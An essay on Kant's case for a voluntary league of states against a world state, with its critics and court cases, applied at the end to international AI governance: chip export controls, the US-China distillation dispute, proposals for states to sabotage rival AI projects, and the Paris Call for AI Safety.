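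How much safer the dictator is depends on what his subjects may do. On the usual reading, Kant denies them any right to revolt, so they have to wait for reform. Kleingeld explains that Kant expected despots to ruin themselves by starting wars that their subjects had to pay for, as he thought had happened in France before 1789, but that can take generations. If Byrd and Hruschka are right that Kant's rule against revolution doesn't cover despotisms, the dictator's subjects may overthrow him and then decide for themselves whether to join the federation. Someone can accept this part of their view without agreeing that states may be compelled.

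## Whether a league without coercive power is enough

Kant thinks states ought to join his voluntary league, although nobody may force them to. It isn't obvious what they would gain, because any member may reject the congress's findings or leave. Friedrich Gentz, a Prussian writer who had studied under Kant, made this point in 1800. In the passage Kleingeld quotes, Gentz says states will honour a free treaty only while no signatory has both the will and the power to break it. But under that condition, there would be peace even without the treaty.

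The League of Nations, founded in 1920, seems to bear Gentz out. Japan, one of its leading members, invaded Manchuria, in north-east China, in 1931. In 1933 the League's assembly refused to recognise the state that Japan had set up there, and Japan announced that it was leaving the League.

Kleingeld replies that even a weak league gives states permanent channels for complaints and people whose job is to arbitrate. Without one, two governments in a crisis have to find their own mediator, and they may not look for one at all. Kant never claimed that the league would stop every war. Kleingeld thinks it should be judged by whether it can prevent some wars and delay or shorten others, so that states have time to reform themselves. Sceptics can easily list the wars that leagues failed to stop, but she says that, to be fair, they should also count the wars that mediation averted, which are much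 harder to identify.

Gentz also assumes that joining a league does not change a government's will. Suppose two governments claim the same island, and each suspects the other of planning to seize it. Neither wants a war, but each would rather strike first than second. Both have the will and the power to break the peace, until the league's neutral commission reports that neither fleet has left port. The league has no ships, but its report has changed what both governments want to do.

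This answers Gentz on peace, but Kant wanted more from public law than peace. States' rights stay provisional even if the states never fight. To make those rights conclusive, somebody would have to make law for states, judge their disputes and enforce the result. Kant's league clearly has no enforcer, so its defenders have to show that states can do without one.

### Ripstein's case for a court

In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Ripstein argues that states need only a judge, not a lawgiver or an enforcer. *Ripstein and International Right* (2010), a scholar's blog post about the book, explains his reasoning. On this account, individuals need all three because they acquire things. States don't acquire their territory if, as Ripstein holds, it is more like a body than like property. The only remaining problem is then honest disagreement, which Kant's permanent congress would deal with by hearing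 disputes as if in a lawsuit.

One state might sink a ship it believes is laying mines, while the ship's government insists the ship was mapping the seabed. Both governments say they are defending themselves, and both may be sincere. A court could decide between them even if it had no army to enforce its ruling.

Ripstein also relies on the public character of states. He argues that, unlike a private person, who may pursue her own purposes at other people's expense, a state exists only to maintain a legal order for its people, so it has no private purposes that could lead it to attack anyone. The blog post points out that Kant never makes this argument explicitly. The argument also describes states as they should be. Many actual kings had private purposes, and their neighbours had good reason to want assurance.

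The post also cites *Theory and Practice*, where Kant calls for a law of nations with public laws backed by a power to which every state must submit (8:312). Ripstein could answer that Kant had dropped this demand by 1795. But Kant may have dropped it because he thought nobody had the right to impose such a power on states, not because he thought they could manage without it. His ban on compulsion explains the change at least as well as Ripstein's theory does.

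Varden would also expect a longer list of problems, since *International and Cosmopolitan Political Obligations* finds that Kant's argument about assurance has a counterpart among states. Even if Ripstein is right about territory, a state that has paid another for gas in advance needs assurance of delivery, just as a private buyer would.

A court alone also doesn't solve the problem of lawgiving. To decide which of two states is the aggressor, judges usually have to know where the border is, which requires a rule about borders. General principles don't determine whether a border along a river moves when the river does, or how far a coastal state's waters extend. States can settle such matters by treaty, and a congress could draft the treaties for them, but the treaties would bind only the states that signed. If the judges made up a rule, they would be legislating for states that had authorised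 them only to judge.

### Mikalsen's defence of the league

Most defenders of the league treat it as the best states can do for now. Mikalsen (2010), in *In Defense of Kant's League of States*, argues that it is the right arrangement in principle and that a world state would conflict with right. He points to Kant's statement that the league has a necessary connection with the concept of international right (8:356). Kant also calls a federative condition the only rightful one compatible with the freedom of states (8:385). These passages are hard to reconcile with the view that Kant saw the league as a stopgap, but his word "surrogate" is just as hard to reconcile with Mikalsen's reading.

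Mikalsen's main argument is that a court is enough for a rightful condition because, once there is one, no state has to do wrong. In the state of nature, which has no court, even a state that loves justice must either impose its own judgment on its neighbour in a dispute or give in to its neighbour's judgment. Either way, one party's will rules the other. Once there is a court, the state can submit the dispute and accept the ruling. If it rejects the ruling, it does wrong, but it could have done otherwise.

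He thinks states need such rulings on when defensive force is rightful and where borders lie. He follows Ripstein in treating a state's territory as its body, so he thinks states don't need a guarantee that others will comply. A person may always fight off an attacker, and her right to be left alone doesn't depend on assurance that others will respect it.

Mikalsen also defends the right to leave the league. Kant says in §54 that members may renounce the alliance so as not to be drawn into an actual war among the others. If the league could order its members to enforce its rulings, a farmer in Portugal might have to die in a quarrel between Sweden and Denmark. On Mikalsen's reading of Kant, a state may ask its citizens to risk their lives for its own survival, but it treats them as mere means if it makes them fight in other states' quarrels.

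This explains what an unenforced court achieves better than the appeal to mediation does, because it shows how the court changes the legal position even when nobody obeys it. Suppose a joint court in the earlier river dispute awards the sixty farms to the southern state, and the northern army stays. Before the ruling, each state had only its own reading of the treaty. Now the south can act on a judgment that both states had authorised. If the south is strong enough, it may drive the northern army out without being judge in its own case.

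If the south is weak, however, it has a favourable ruling but still does not have the farms. Kant holds that a conclusive right must be both settled and secured, and the south's right is only settled. Mikalsen can reply that security matters only for what people acquire, such as property or contractual rights. But this implies that a society of people who owned nothing and made no contracts would need courts but no police, since they would have only their bodies to protect. That is hard to believe. If a court rules that a woman has a right not to be assaulted but nobody will protect her, she still depends on the restraint of everyone stronger than she is.

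The argument about the Portuguese farmer also has a gap. In *Institutionalising Kant's political philosophy*, Ulas (2021) answers a similar argument by Ripstein. Ulas says a world court can give binding rulings without ordering third states to enforce them, because a world executive could enforce them instead. Its soldiers might be volunteers. Portugal would have to help pay for them, but paying taxes for a police force is very different from being sent to fight.

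### What courts have done without an enforcer

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, resembles the body that Ripstein and Mikalsen have in mind. It hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The losing state has a duty to comply. If it fails to comply, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a measure.

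In October 2002 the court ruled that the Bakassi peninsula, an area of swamp and fishing villages near offshore oil, belonged to Cameroon. Nigeria held most of it, had the larger army, and had fought Cameroon there in the 1990s. Most of the inhabitants were Nigerian, and the Nigerian government at first rejected the ruling. But in 2006, after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had brought the two presidents together several times, Nigeria agreed to withdraw, contrary to what Gentz's reasoning would predict. It completed the handover in August 2008.

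The outcome here was due in large part to pressure and bargaining, not to the ruling alone. But because of the ruling, everyone knew what to press for. Without it, outsiders could have urged the two governments to compromise, and Nigeria would probably have kept at least part of the peninsula.

The case also shows what judges do when there is no lawgiver. The court relied mainly on a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany, then the colonial powers on either side of the line. Nigeria argued that Britain had no right to give the land away because it had only promised to protect the local kings and chiefs, but the court disagreed. The judges were impartial, but by Kant's standard the rule they applied began as a unilateral will, because two empires had made it without consulting anyone who lived there.

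The court achieved much less after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 16 March, by thirteen votes to two, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia continued them, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it could veto any resolution to enforce the order.

The court had trouble with judging as well as with enforcement. Russia had never accepted its jurisdiction in general, so Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, which both states had joined. Russia had said it was acting to stop a genocide in eastern Ukraine. In February 2024 the court found that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether Russia's invasion had broken the convention. It therefore could not rule on which state was the aggressor, the sort of question Ripstein thinks states need a court to settle.

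A league could avoid this second problem without coercive power if its members agreed in advance to bring every dispute to its court. But Kant's design doesn't clearly require such a promise, and a government planning an invasion could leave the league first.

### The case for a federal world state

The German philosopher Otfried Höffe, whom *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* quotes, calls the league "a legal solution without security" and concludes that it can only be a transitional stage. He also argues against Kant's defenders that if giving up lawless freedom to protect freedom is contradictory, individuals shouldn't do it either, and if it isn't, states can do it too.

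The world state that Höffe and others want would have few powers. It would protect its members' territory and independence, by force if necessary, and leave them in control of their schools, taxes, criminal law and most of their foreign policy. This weakens the objection that states would disappear into it.

Louis-Philippe Hodgson argues for a world state from the freedom of individuals. In *Kant on Property Rights and the State* (2011), he takes Kant's central political claim to be that rational agents who share a territory may justifiably be forced to live under a state. His 2012 chapter is titled *Realizing External Freedom: The Kantian Argument for a World State*.

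Starting from individuals helps in the dispute with Ripstein because it makes the status of territory less important. For example, a woman might fish in waters that two states claim. Her own government has licensed her, but the other state's navy can seize her boat whenever it chooses, and no court she can reach has authority over its captain. Her livelihood depends on a foreign government's choice, so she lacks external freedom whether the sea is her state's body or its property.

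Under a league without coercive power, a state can protect its citizens only as far as its strength goes. Citizens of weak states would then have less external freedom than citizens of strong ones, but Kant says that everyone has this freedom equally. So it isn't enough for a defender of the league to say that her own state protects her.

Pallikkathayil sides with Hodgson here, and thinks that a federal world state could be rightful even if it was founded by force. Both face the difficulty that a federal government able to restrain its strongest member must be stronger than every member. A republic inside it would keep its laws only while that government respected the limits of its authority. Citizens already run this risk with their national governments, but they can sometimes flee abroad, which would be impossible under a world state.

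### Asylum and the limits of a league

Almost everyone in this debate considers only relations between states. Ulas thinks this is a mistake, because Kant makes each level of public right depend on the others, and asks whether a league could also secure the cosmopolitan right of foreigners who arrive at a state's borders.

Kant says that a state may turn a visitor away if it can do so without destroying him. In his drafts for *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he adds that the inhabitants of a coast may not chase a ship sheltering from a storm back into danger. Ulas reads this as a modest right of asylum. Christopher Meckstroth disagrees and thinks Kant only wanted to deny European powers an excuse for war, since they had claimed that peoples who refused to trade with them were doing them an injury. Ulas concedes that the text doesn't settle the matter and says that readers who doubt the asylum reading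 can treat the rest of the argument as conditional on it.

Suppose a man reaches a border and says he will be killed if he is sent home. The government lists his country as safe and wants to deport him. Each is judging their own case, as two neighbours would in a state of nature. A league of states can't represent them both, because the man isn't a member. His own state might represent him, but it may be the one trying to kill him, and some refugees have no state.

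Ulas uses this case against the philosopher Katrin Flikschuh, who defends the league on different grounds from Ripstein's. She argues that a state is a special kind of moral person because its will is sovereign. In her view, putting it under a higher sovereign would deny what it is, so it has to hold itself to its duties. Ulas points out that the refugee isn't sovereign, so he has no such exemption. Even if the league added a chamber to represent individuals and a court to hear their appeals, the two sides would not be equal, because the refugee would have to go if he lost, while the state could respond to a loss by leaving the league, ignoring the ruling and deporting him anyway. Yet Kant says that the right to freedom includes not being bound by others to more than one can bind them to in turn (6:237).

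The refugee case is also a problem for Ripstein. If territory is a body, someone who enters it without permission commits something like battery. A duty to admit refugees would then be a duty to put up with battery, which Kant can't have meant. Kant's treatment of emergencies between individuals supports Ulas here. He denies that a shipwrecked man has any right to push another man off a plank to save himself, even though no court could sensibly punish him for doing so. If the refugee has a right to stay, a state's territory must differ from a person's body in some relevant way.

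Ulas suggests that states differ from people in that a state could have had other borders, while a person could not have had another body. He thinks that, for purposes of asylum, territory is simply land that the citizens claim, and the refugee challenges their claim by appealing to the right to be somewhere. The citizens are then in the same position as any settler who wants to exclude others. Their claim needs a lawgiver who speaks for everyone, a judge and an enforcer, so it raises all three of the problems that Kant found among individuals.

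Ulas concludes, tentatively from the argument against Flikschuh and more firmly from the one against Ripstein, that cosmopolitan right points toward a federal world government. This government could be very limited. It might decide only questions of cosmopolitan right and leave relations between states to a league. Thomas Mertens has objected that nobody would be a foreigner under a world government, so there would be no cosmopolitan right left to protect. Ulas answers that world citizenship need not include a right to live wherever one likes, so the member states could still have their own citizens and treat everyone else as visitors.

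The argument about equality is good, but a treaty can reduce the inequality more than Ulas allows. Individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights, and a state leaving the court's founding convention must give six months' notice and remains answerable for what it does in the meantime. It can't lawfully deport a refugee right after losing the case just by announcing that it will leave. But it can still leave eventually or disobey the court, so the treaty improves the refugee's position without making it equal.

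### Habermas and world law without a world state

Habermas changed his mind about what should replace the league. In his 1995 essay, which Mikalsen quotes, he complained that Kant never explains how a union without legally binding obligations could last. He wanted to turn the United Nations into a cosmopolitan democracy with stronger coercive powers. Some years later he gave up the idea of a world state. According to Kleingeld, he had come to think that people will accept a state's decisions only if they share a collective identity, and that humanity as a whole can't have one.

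Habermas, in *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?*, a chapter he wrote after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, adds that Kant confused a state with a constitution. A state is a hierarchy of offices that can exercise power, whereas a constitution lays down the rights that free and equal members grant one another. The French and American revolutions produced both together. Kant took these revolutions as his model and concluded that a world constitution would require a world republic.

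Like Kleingeld, Habermas thinks comparing states to individuals in a state of nature is misleading, because citizens of existing states already have legal freedoms to lose. He adds that within countries, rulers had power first and law gradually limited it, whereas states already recognise one another as legal equals but lack a power above them to carry out common decisions. He therefore expects that power to grow piece by piece within organisations that states have already joined.

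He proposes a system with several levels. A reformed United Nations would keep the peace and protect human rights, and could enforce its decisions only on those two subjects. Below it, the major powers would negotiate about the world economy and the environment in permanent conferences. Since few states are large enough to negotiate effectively, most would have to join regional unions like the European Union. States would continue to exist, but even the strongest could no longer lawfully settle a dispute by war.

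The European Union is his best evidence that law can bind states without a central monopoly of force. Its members obey its law although they control all the police and soldiers. In October 2021, its highest court fined Poland a million euros a day for keeping a disciplinary system for judges that the court had ordered it to suspend. When Poland didn't pay, the European Commission deducted the money from funds Poland was due to receive.

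This is a kind of enforcement, and it shows that Kant's league and a world army are not the only options. It may also help with a puzzle Mikalsen finds in Varden's work. Varden denies that an international authority could ever have a permanent monopoly on coercion, yet she wants it to have all three branches of a republican government. Mikalsen can't see what the executive would do. It could do roughly what the European Commission did to Poland. But the fine worked only because Poland wanted to remain a member, so Gentz could say that Poland had the power to leave but lacked the will.

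In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation, over the objections of several allies. Habermas thinks that even if the United States could have achieved the UN's goals more effectively than the UN itself, it would be better to keep slowly building international law than to rely on the decisions of a well-meaning superpower. This is close to Kant's view that good results don't give one party authority over the rest.

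It doesn't explain how the UN would have stopped the invasion. If the UN has no army of its own, it has to borrow soldiers from its members, and the strongest members have the most soldiers to lend. The UN could enforce a border ruling against a small country fairly easily, but against the United States, Russia or China it would be little stronger than Kant's league. A small state's rights would then be secure against its small neighbours but still provisional against the great powers.

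## One state making rules for advanced AI that bind the others

The states hardest for an international body to restrain also lead in artificial intelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that only two countries and a few companies had the capacity to turn AI into weapons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant the United States and China. Either might decide that other countries can't be trusted to develop advanced AI freely, and start making rules for everyone.

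*Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) uses Kantian ethics to examine the European Union's AI Act and the UN report *Governing AI for Humanity*, looking for tension between the two documents' stated principles and how they operate. Whether one state may bind another is a separate question for Kant's theory of right. The verdicts below on particular AI measures are inferences from that theory, and none comes from a published Kantian argument about AI.

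### From domestic law to an enforced ban

Developers train advanced AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best of these chips. A state that is home to leading developers and chip companies can therefore affect AI abroad without using military force.

The mildest step a state can take is to regulate its own developers. Suppose American law required inspectors to test every new model before its release, so that users in Kenya got it six months late. The Kenyans would be worse off, but they would have no new duty, and they had no right to the model in the first place. On Kant's account, such a law needs only the authority of the people it governs. In September 2026 the US government settled for less than such a law. President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The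 Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

A state might also set conditions for access to its market or its chips. Kant's cosmopolitan right allows foreigners to offer trade, but nobody has to accept. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he praises China and Japan for restricting European traders after seeing how those traders behaved elsewhere. China let them approach but not enter, and Japan admitted only the Dutch, whom it kept apart from its own people. By the same reasoning, the United States may refuse to sell chips to China. It may also sell them on the condition that the buyer reports every large training run, because a buyer who accepts the condition has agreed to that duty.

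Some conditions bind people who never agreed to them. Since 2022 the United States has required licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, even when a foreign company makes them abroad using American technology. A manufacturer that accepted this rule when it bought American equipment can't complain. But if the United States adds the rule years later, it is telling a foreign company what to do with its own goods. That case is borderline, because if the only penalty is that Americans stop supplying the company, the United States is still just refusing to trade.

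A refusal to trade can have the same result as a ban. Suppose the only three countries that make the machines needed for advanced chips agree to sell none to a fourth. The fourth country can't build advanced AI, and it may not care much whether Kant would say it has lost freedom or only options. The difference becomes important if its engineers learn to build the machines themselves. The three countries have no claim to stop those engineers if they have merely refused to sell, but by imposing a ban they would claim a right to stop them, even by destroying their factory.

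A leading state could instead propose a voluntary agreement in which it accepts the same limits as everyone else who signs. This is consistent with Kant's theory. The members may even agree on penalties for breaking the rules, but they can't impose duties on a state that stays out.

A state might forbid others to build advanced AI and enforce the ban. It could announce that nobody may train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that it will disable any data centre used to do so. This would put every other country under a new obligation. Even if 150 states announced the ban together, it would still come from a unilateral will, because they would be making law for the rest. Kant denies that states may be forced under a common authority, and this ban would give its targets even less than such an authority would, since they would have no part in making the rule.

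### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer might put a million questions to a rival's model and use the answers to train its own. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

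In July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions, China called on the United States to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. As Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported, a spokesperson said the accusations had no legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. The ministry offered talks on equal terms and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese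 firms.

Distillation matters because it may weaken the American restrictions on chip sales. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

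This is the kind of dispute Kant had in mind when he said that international right also covers relations between private persons in different states. It began between companies and their customers, and within months two governments were threatening each other. An American court could hear a complaint by OpenAI, but it would have little power over a Chinese company with no property in the United States. No court has authority over both governments on the question.

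Part of the American complaint doesn't depend on any new rule. A company that opens an account and accepts the terms of service has made an agreement. If it then uses the model's answers to train a competing model, or opens hundreds of accounts under false names to avoid detection, the American developer can say that the company broke its word. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, defends distillation in general and doesn't address this point. But an agreement binds only those who made it, and a developer that collects answers other people have posted online may never have accepted any terms.

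The American companies would need something like a property right in their models' outputs to object to that developer as well. They might appeal to the money and work they put into the models, but Kant denies that work by itself makes anything one's own. In §15 of the *Doctrine of Right* he says that cultivating land is only an outward sign of having taken possession of it, and that other signs take less trouble.

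Kant also wrote about a similar dispute in his own time. The Austrian court was encouraging printers in Vienna to reprint books that Leipzig publishers had paid for, and a Saxon ban could not stop them. In a 1785 essay on unauthorised publishing, Kant sided with the original publishers, but on narrow grounds. He regarded a book as the author's speech to the public, which the publisher delivers on the author's behalf, and he concluded that a pirate printer speaks in the author's name without permission. He did not object to people thoroughly reworking a book and publishing the result under their own names, or copying a work of art they had bought.

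A Chinese company that trains a model on answers from American models normally offers it under its own name, so the company is more like someone who reworks a book than someone who pirates it. The comparison is imperfect, because Kant was thinking of a writer addressing readers, not a machine producing text on demand. Even so, it suggests that a general ban on distillation would be a new law, which neither country can make for the other.

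The American government may still respond in ways that create no new duties for others, such as letting its companies close suspicious accounts or keeping Chinese models out of its own market. But it would impose a new duty if it forbade companies in Brazil or Indonesia to use a Chinese model because of how the developer trained it. It would also find it hard to justify demanding restraint from Chinese developers while allowing American developers to distil Chinese models freely.

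Both sides have shown some willingness to talk. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, so the Americans can say they sought peaceful redress before threatening penalties. China can point to the ministry's September offer to talk. But offering to talk does not commit either side to accept somebody else's ruling. *Is EU law positive cosmopolitan right à la Kant?* (2025) explains that peace, for Kant, means that people and states can take disputes about their dealings to a court instead of fighting over them.

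The two governments could settle the factual half of the dispute by appointing a joint panel. Engineers from both countries, with a neutral chair, could examine account records and decide whether a company had broken its agreement. The panel couldn't decide whether distillation should be allowed in general unless the governments first agreed on a rule, and even that rule wouldn't bind a developer in France.

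### The case for acting alone

Some dangers may arrive before states can agree on how to handle them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the general problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

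Bostrom illustrates this with a version of history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Anyone could build one with some metal, glass and a source of electricity, without rare uranium or a large factory. Most people would never use such a weapon, but with billions of people in the world, someone would. Police forces are good at catching criminals after the fact but much worse at stopping every attempt in advance. States also lack a dependable way to solve problems that need all of them to cooperate. Bostrom argues that a world with these weaknesses would probably be devastated if it invented a technology like this, unless it became far better at preventive policing and global governance.

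He doesn't claim to know that such a ball is in the urn, and he acknowledges that the powers needed to guard against one would be dangerous too. If advanced AI is a black ball, however, a single state could defeat a voluntary agreement. If 190 states agreed not to build a system that its makers can't control, and one state built it anyway, the system would threaten people in all the others just as much as if they had never signed.

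Bostrom's argument supports stronger global governance, but it does not by itself give one state a reason to impose it. A defender of unilateral rules has to add that the leading state can act now, while a global agreement would take many years. She might also say that the leader's technical advantage won't last, so a ban it can enforce this year may be impossible to enforce in three years. If these claims are true, waiting for everyone's consent could lead to human extinction.

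*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a different argument for states acting without a common authority. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing toward AI far more capable than humans threatens its rivals, because the state could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system could harm everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it gets that far.

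*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "mutual assured AI malfunction" for a standoff between states that can sabotage each other's AI projects, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying on a project and then covertly interfere with a training run. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The hope is that no state will start a race it expects others to sabotage. The paper recommends that states make their likely responses clear, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections to reduce suspicion. It combines deterrence with controls on chips, meant to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

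This kind of standoff is less one-sided than a ban announced by one country, because American projects would be as exposed to sabotage as Chinese ones. But there is no common rule for deciding which projects are too dangerous, so each government would decide for itself and act on its decision.

### What Kant's account can reply

Kant would deny that a state gains authority over others by being right about a danger, even when millions of lives are at stake. If the United States may destroy a Chinese data centre because American experts consider the project reckless, China may do the same to an American one on the advice of its own experts. A rule that lets each state act on its own judgment therefore does not protect the more careful state from the less careful one.

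One state enforced a limit on another in June 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of the reactor, while Israel had stayed outside the treaty and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. Israel may have judged Iraq's intentions correctly, but it was enforcing a limit that it hadn't accepted for itself.

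Kant's objection to deterrence would also extend to its methods. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he lists spying among the dishonourable practices that states should avoid in war, because it exploits other people's dishonesty and its use carries over into peacetime. Mutual sabotage depends on spying, since a government has to know how far its rival's project has progressed. It could get some of the same information from agreed inspections, which would make a later agreement easier rather than harder.

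On Kant's view, a state worried about a neighbour's project may still demand that the neighbour join it in a lawful arrangement. It could offer to open its own laboratories to a joint inspectorate if the neighbour did the same, and agree in advance to stop any project the inspectors considered too dangerous. If the neighbour accepted, the two states would have a common judge on this question. A neighbour that refused would have a much weaker case for saying that its own judgment deserved respect.

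The reply is less convincing when there is no time for such an offer, or when a rival rejects it and carries on. Kant wrote about wars, which states usually survive. A defeated people keeps its right to form a commonwealth, and a bad peace can give way to a better one. His patience with slow reform depends heavily on later generations being there to finish it, and a mistake that killed everyone would leave nobody to set up a rightful condition.

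Kant considered whether right should yield to consequences that bad, and in *Toward Perpetual Peace* he defends the saying "let justice be done, though the world perish". He takes it to mean that justice should prevail even if all the rogues in the world die. This doesn't help much with AI, because people who had no part in building the system would also die, all because a state that could have saved them thought it lacked the authority.

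One could answer for Kant by extending his account of provisional rights to emergency measures, though he does not do so himself. A state that stopped a foreign AI project might claim to be acting only until a common authority could take over. To make that claim credible, it would have to publish its evidence, do no more than necessary, hold its own developers to the same limit, and accept a later ruling on whether it had been justified. But the state would still decide for itself whether there was an emergency, so a government that only wanted to keep its lead could appear to meet most of these conditions.

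Kant describes a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself, and who does wrong but goes unpunished. On a similar, less generous view, a state that destroyed a foreign laboratory to save the world might have no right to do so and yet deserve no punishment. But the state has a stronger case than the shipwrecked man, because a reckless developer may have endangered everybody, unlike the man who was pushed off the plank.

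### Whether dangerous development already wrongs others

A state could also defend a ban by appealing to a right everyone already has, the right not to be killed or injured. On Kant's account, anyone may use force to stop an act that violates this right. If building certain AI systems is such an act, as it may be in the case of the reckless developer, a state that prevents it is enforcing its people's existing right rather than making a law for others.

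If a foreign laboratory's system is shutting down hospitals in another country and the laboratory won't turn it off, that country may clearly disable it, because the victims' right not to be attacked didn't come from any treaty. The country could also act if the laboratory were about to launch such a system on purpose, because Kant doesn't require people to wait until an attacker has struck.

Most of the dangers people fear from advanced AI are different, because a developer who doesn't mean to harm anyone may still be risking other people's lives. Almost everything people do creates some risk for others. People who live under a flight path can't forbid all flights because a plane might crash into their house, but they can object if the airline never services its engines. Somewhere between these cases the risk becomes a wrong, and we can't work out where from the right not to be killed alone.

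States have settled a similar question before. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the matter to a joint tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may allow serious injury of this kind to another's territory. The farmers already had a right to undamaged land, but they needed a tribunal to decide what that right required of the smelter, which it did by limiting how much sulphur dioxide the smelter could release.

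An AI tribunal would have a harder job because the worst harm from AI hasn't happened and may never happen, whereas the farmers could point to dead trees. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want to slow development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. If people who know the technology this well disagree, two well-meaning governments could too.

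A limit on computing power is therefore mostly new law, even if its purpose is to protect an existing right. Suppose the United States forbids training runs above a certain size. The right to life does not imply that exact limit, and another government might choose one ten times higher without being reckless. The argument from existing rights is stronger against a developer whose own tests show a serious danger and who goes ahead without safeguards. A state that stopped that developer could say it was relying on the developer's evidence and not only on its own judgment.

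The argument also applies to the state that uses it. If dangerous development wrongs people abroad, American developers can wrong people in India just as Chinese developers can. American voters can accept a risk for themselves, but not for people in India. Domestic regulation looked harmless earlier because stricter rules only make a product slower or more expensive for foreigners. Lax rules can endanger foreigners, and the state then has no good answer when they object that the decision isn't the state's alone.

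### The Paris Call and Kant's league

Some governments have tried to make common rules by agreement. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the six government signatories. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

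The declaration stayed open to new signatories, so the numbers differ between sources. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including the new signatories Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica.

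The most important non-signatories were the two leading powers, the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States didn't sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta hadn't signed either.

Like Kant's league, the Call is voluntary, has no power to coerce anyone, and started with a few members in the hope that others would join. Kant seems to have had France in mind as the country around which a league might form. The Call's signatories promise to develop common ways of evaluating advanced models, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promise to have a way of shutting down the models they control, including during training. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that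 it sets no shared limits on risk.

The Call offers less than Kant's league in one respect. Kant's permanent congress would hear disputes between members, though it couldn't enforce its findings. The Call leaves oversight to "competent national authorities", and its signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. If French inspectors judged a model too dangerous to release and British inspectors disagreed, the Call names nobody who could decide between them.

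The Call also differs from anything Kant proposed because companies signed it alongside states. Their participation is useful because they build the models. But OpenAI's signature binds only OpenAI, and a future American government could order the company to do something the Call discourages.

Kleingeld's defence of weak leagues partly applies here. Signatories that share test results and warn one another may prevent accidents that nobody will ever hear about, and a government that learns of a rival's failure early has less reason to imagine something worse. The Call can reassure people much less about projects in countries that haven't signed. On Kant's account, a French minister may say that a Chinese developer ought to follow the Call's principles, but not that it has broken a promise.

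To give outsiders a stronger reason to comply, Macron argued in a message to a UN summit on 23 November that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can enter a market. Kant's theory allows states to set this condition for their own markets. A company that refuses loses customers it had no right to, and it may still operate everywhere else. If enough large markets had this condition, the principles would be close to law for any commercial developer. They would not affect a military laboratory, which does not need to sell anything.

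### The UN Secretary-General's call

Barbados and the United Nations jointly hosted the summit that heard Macron's message, in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that can't yet carry them out. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced systems and on ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

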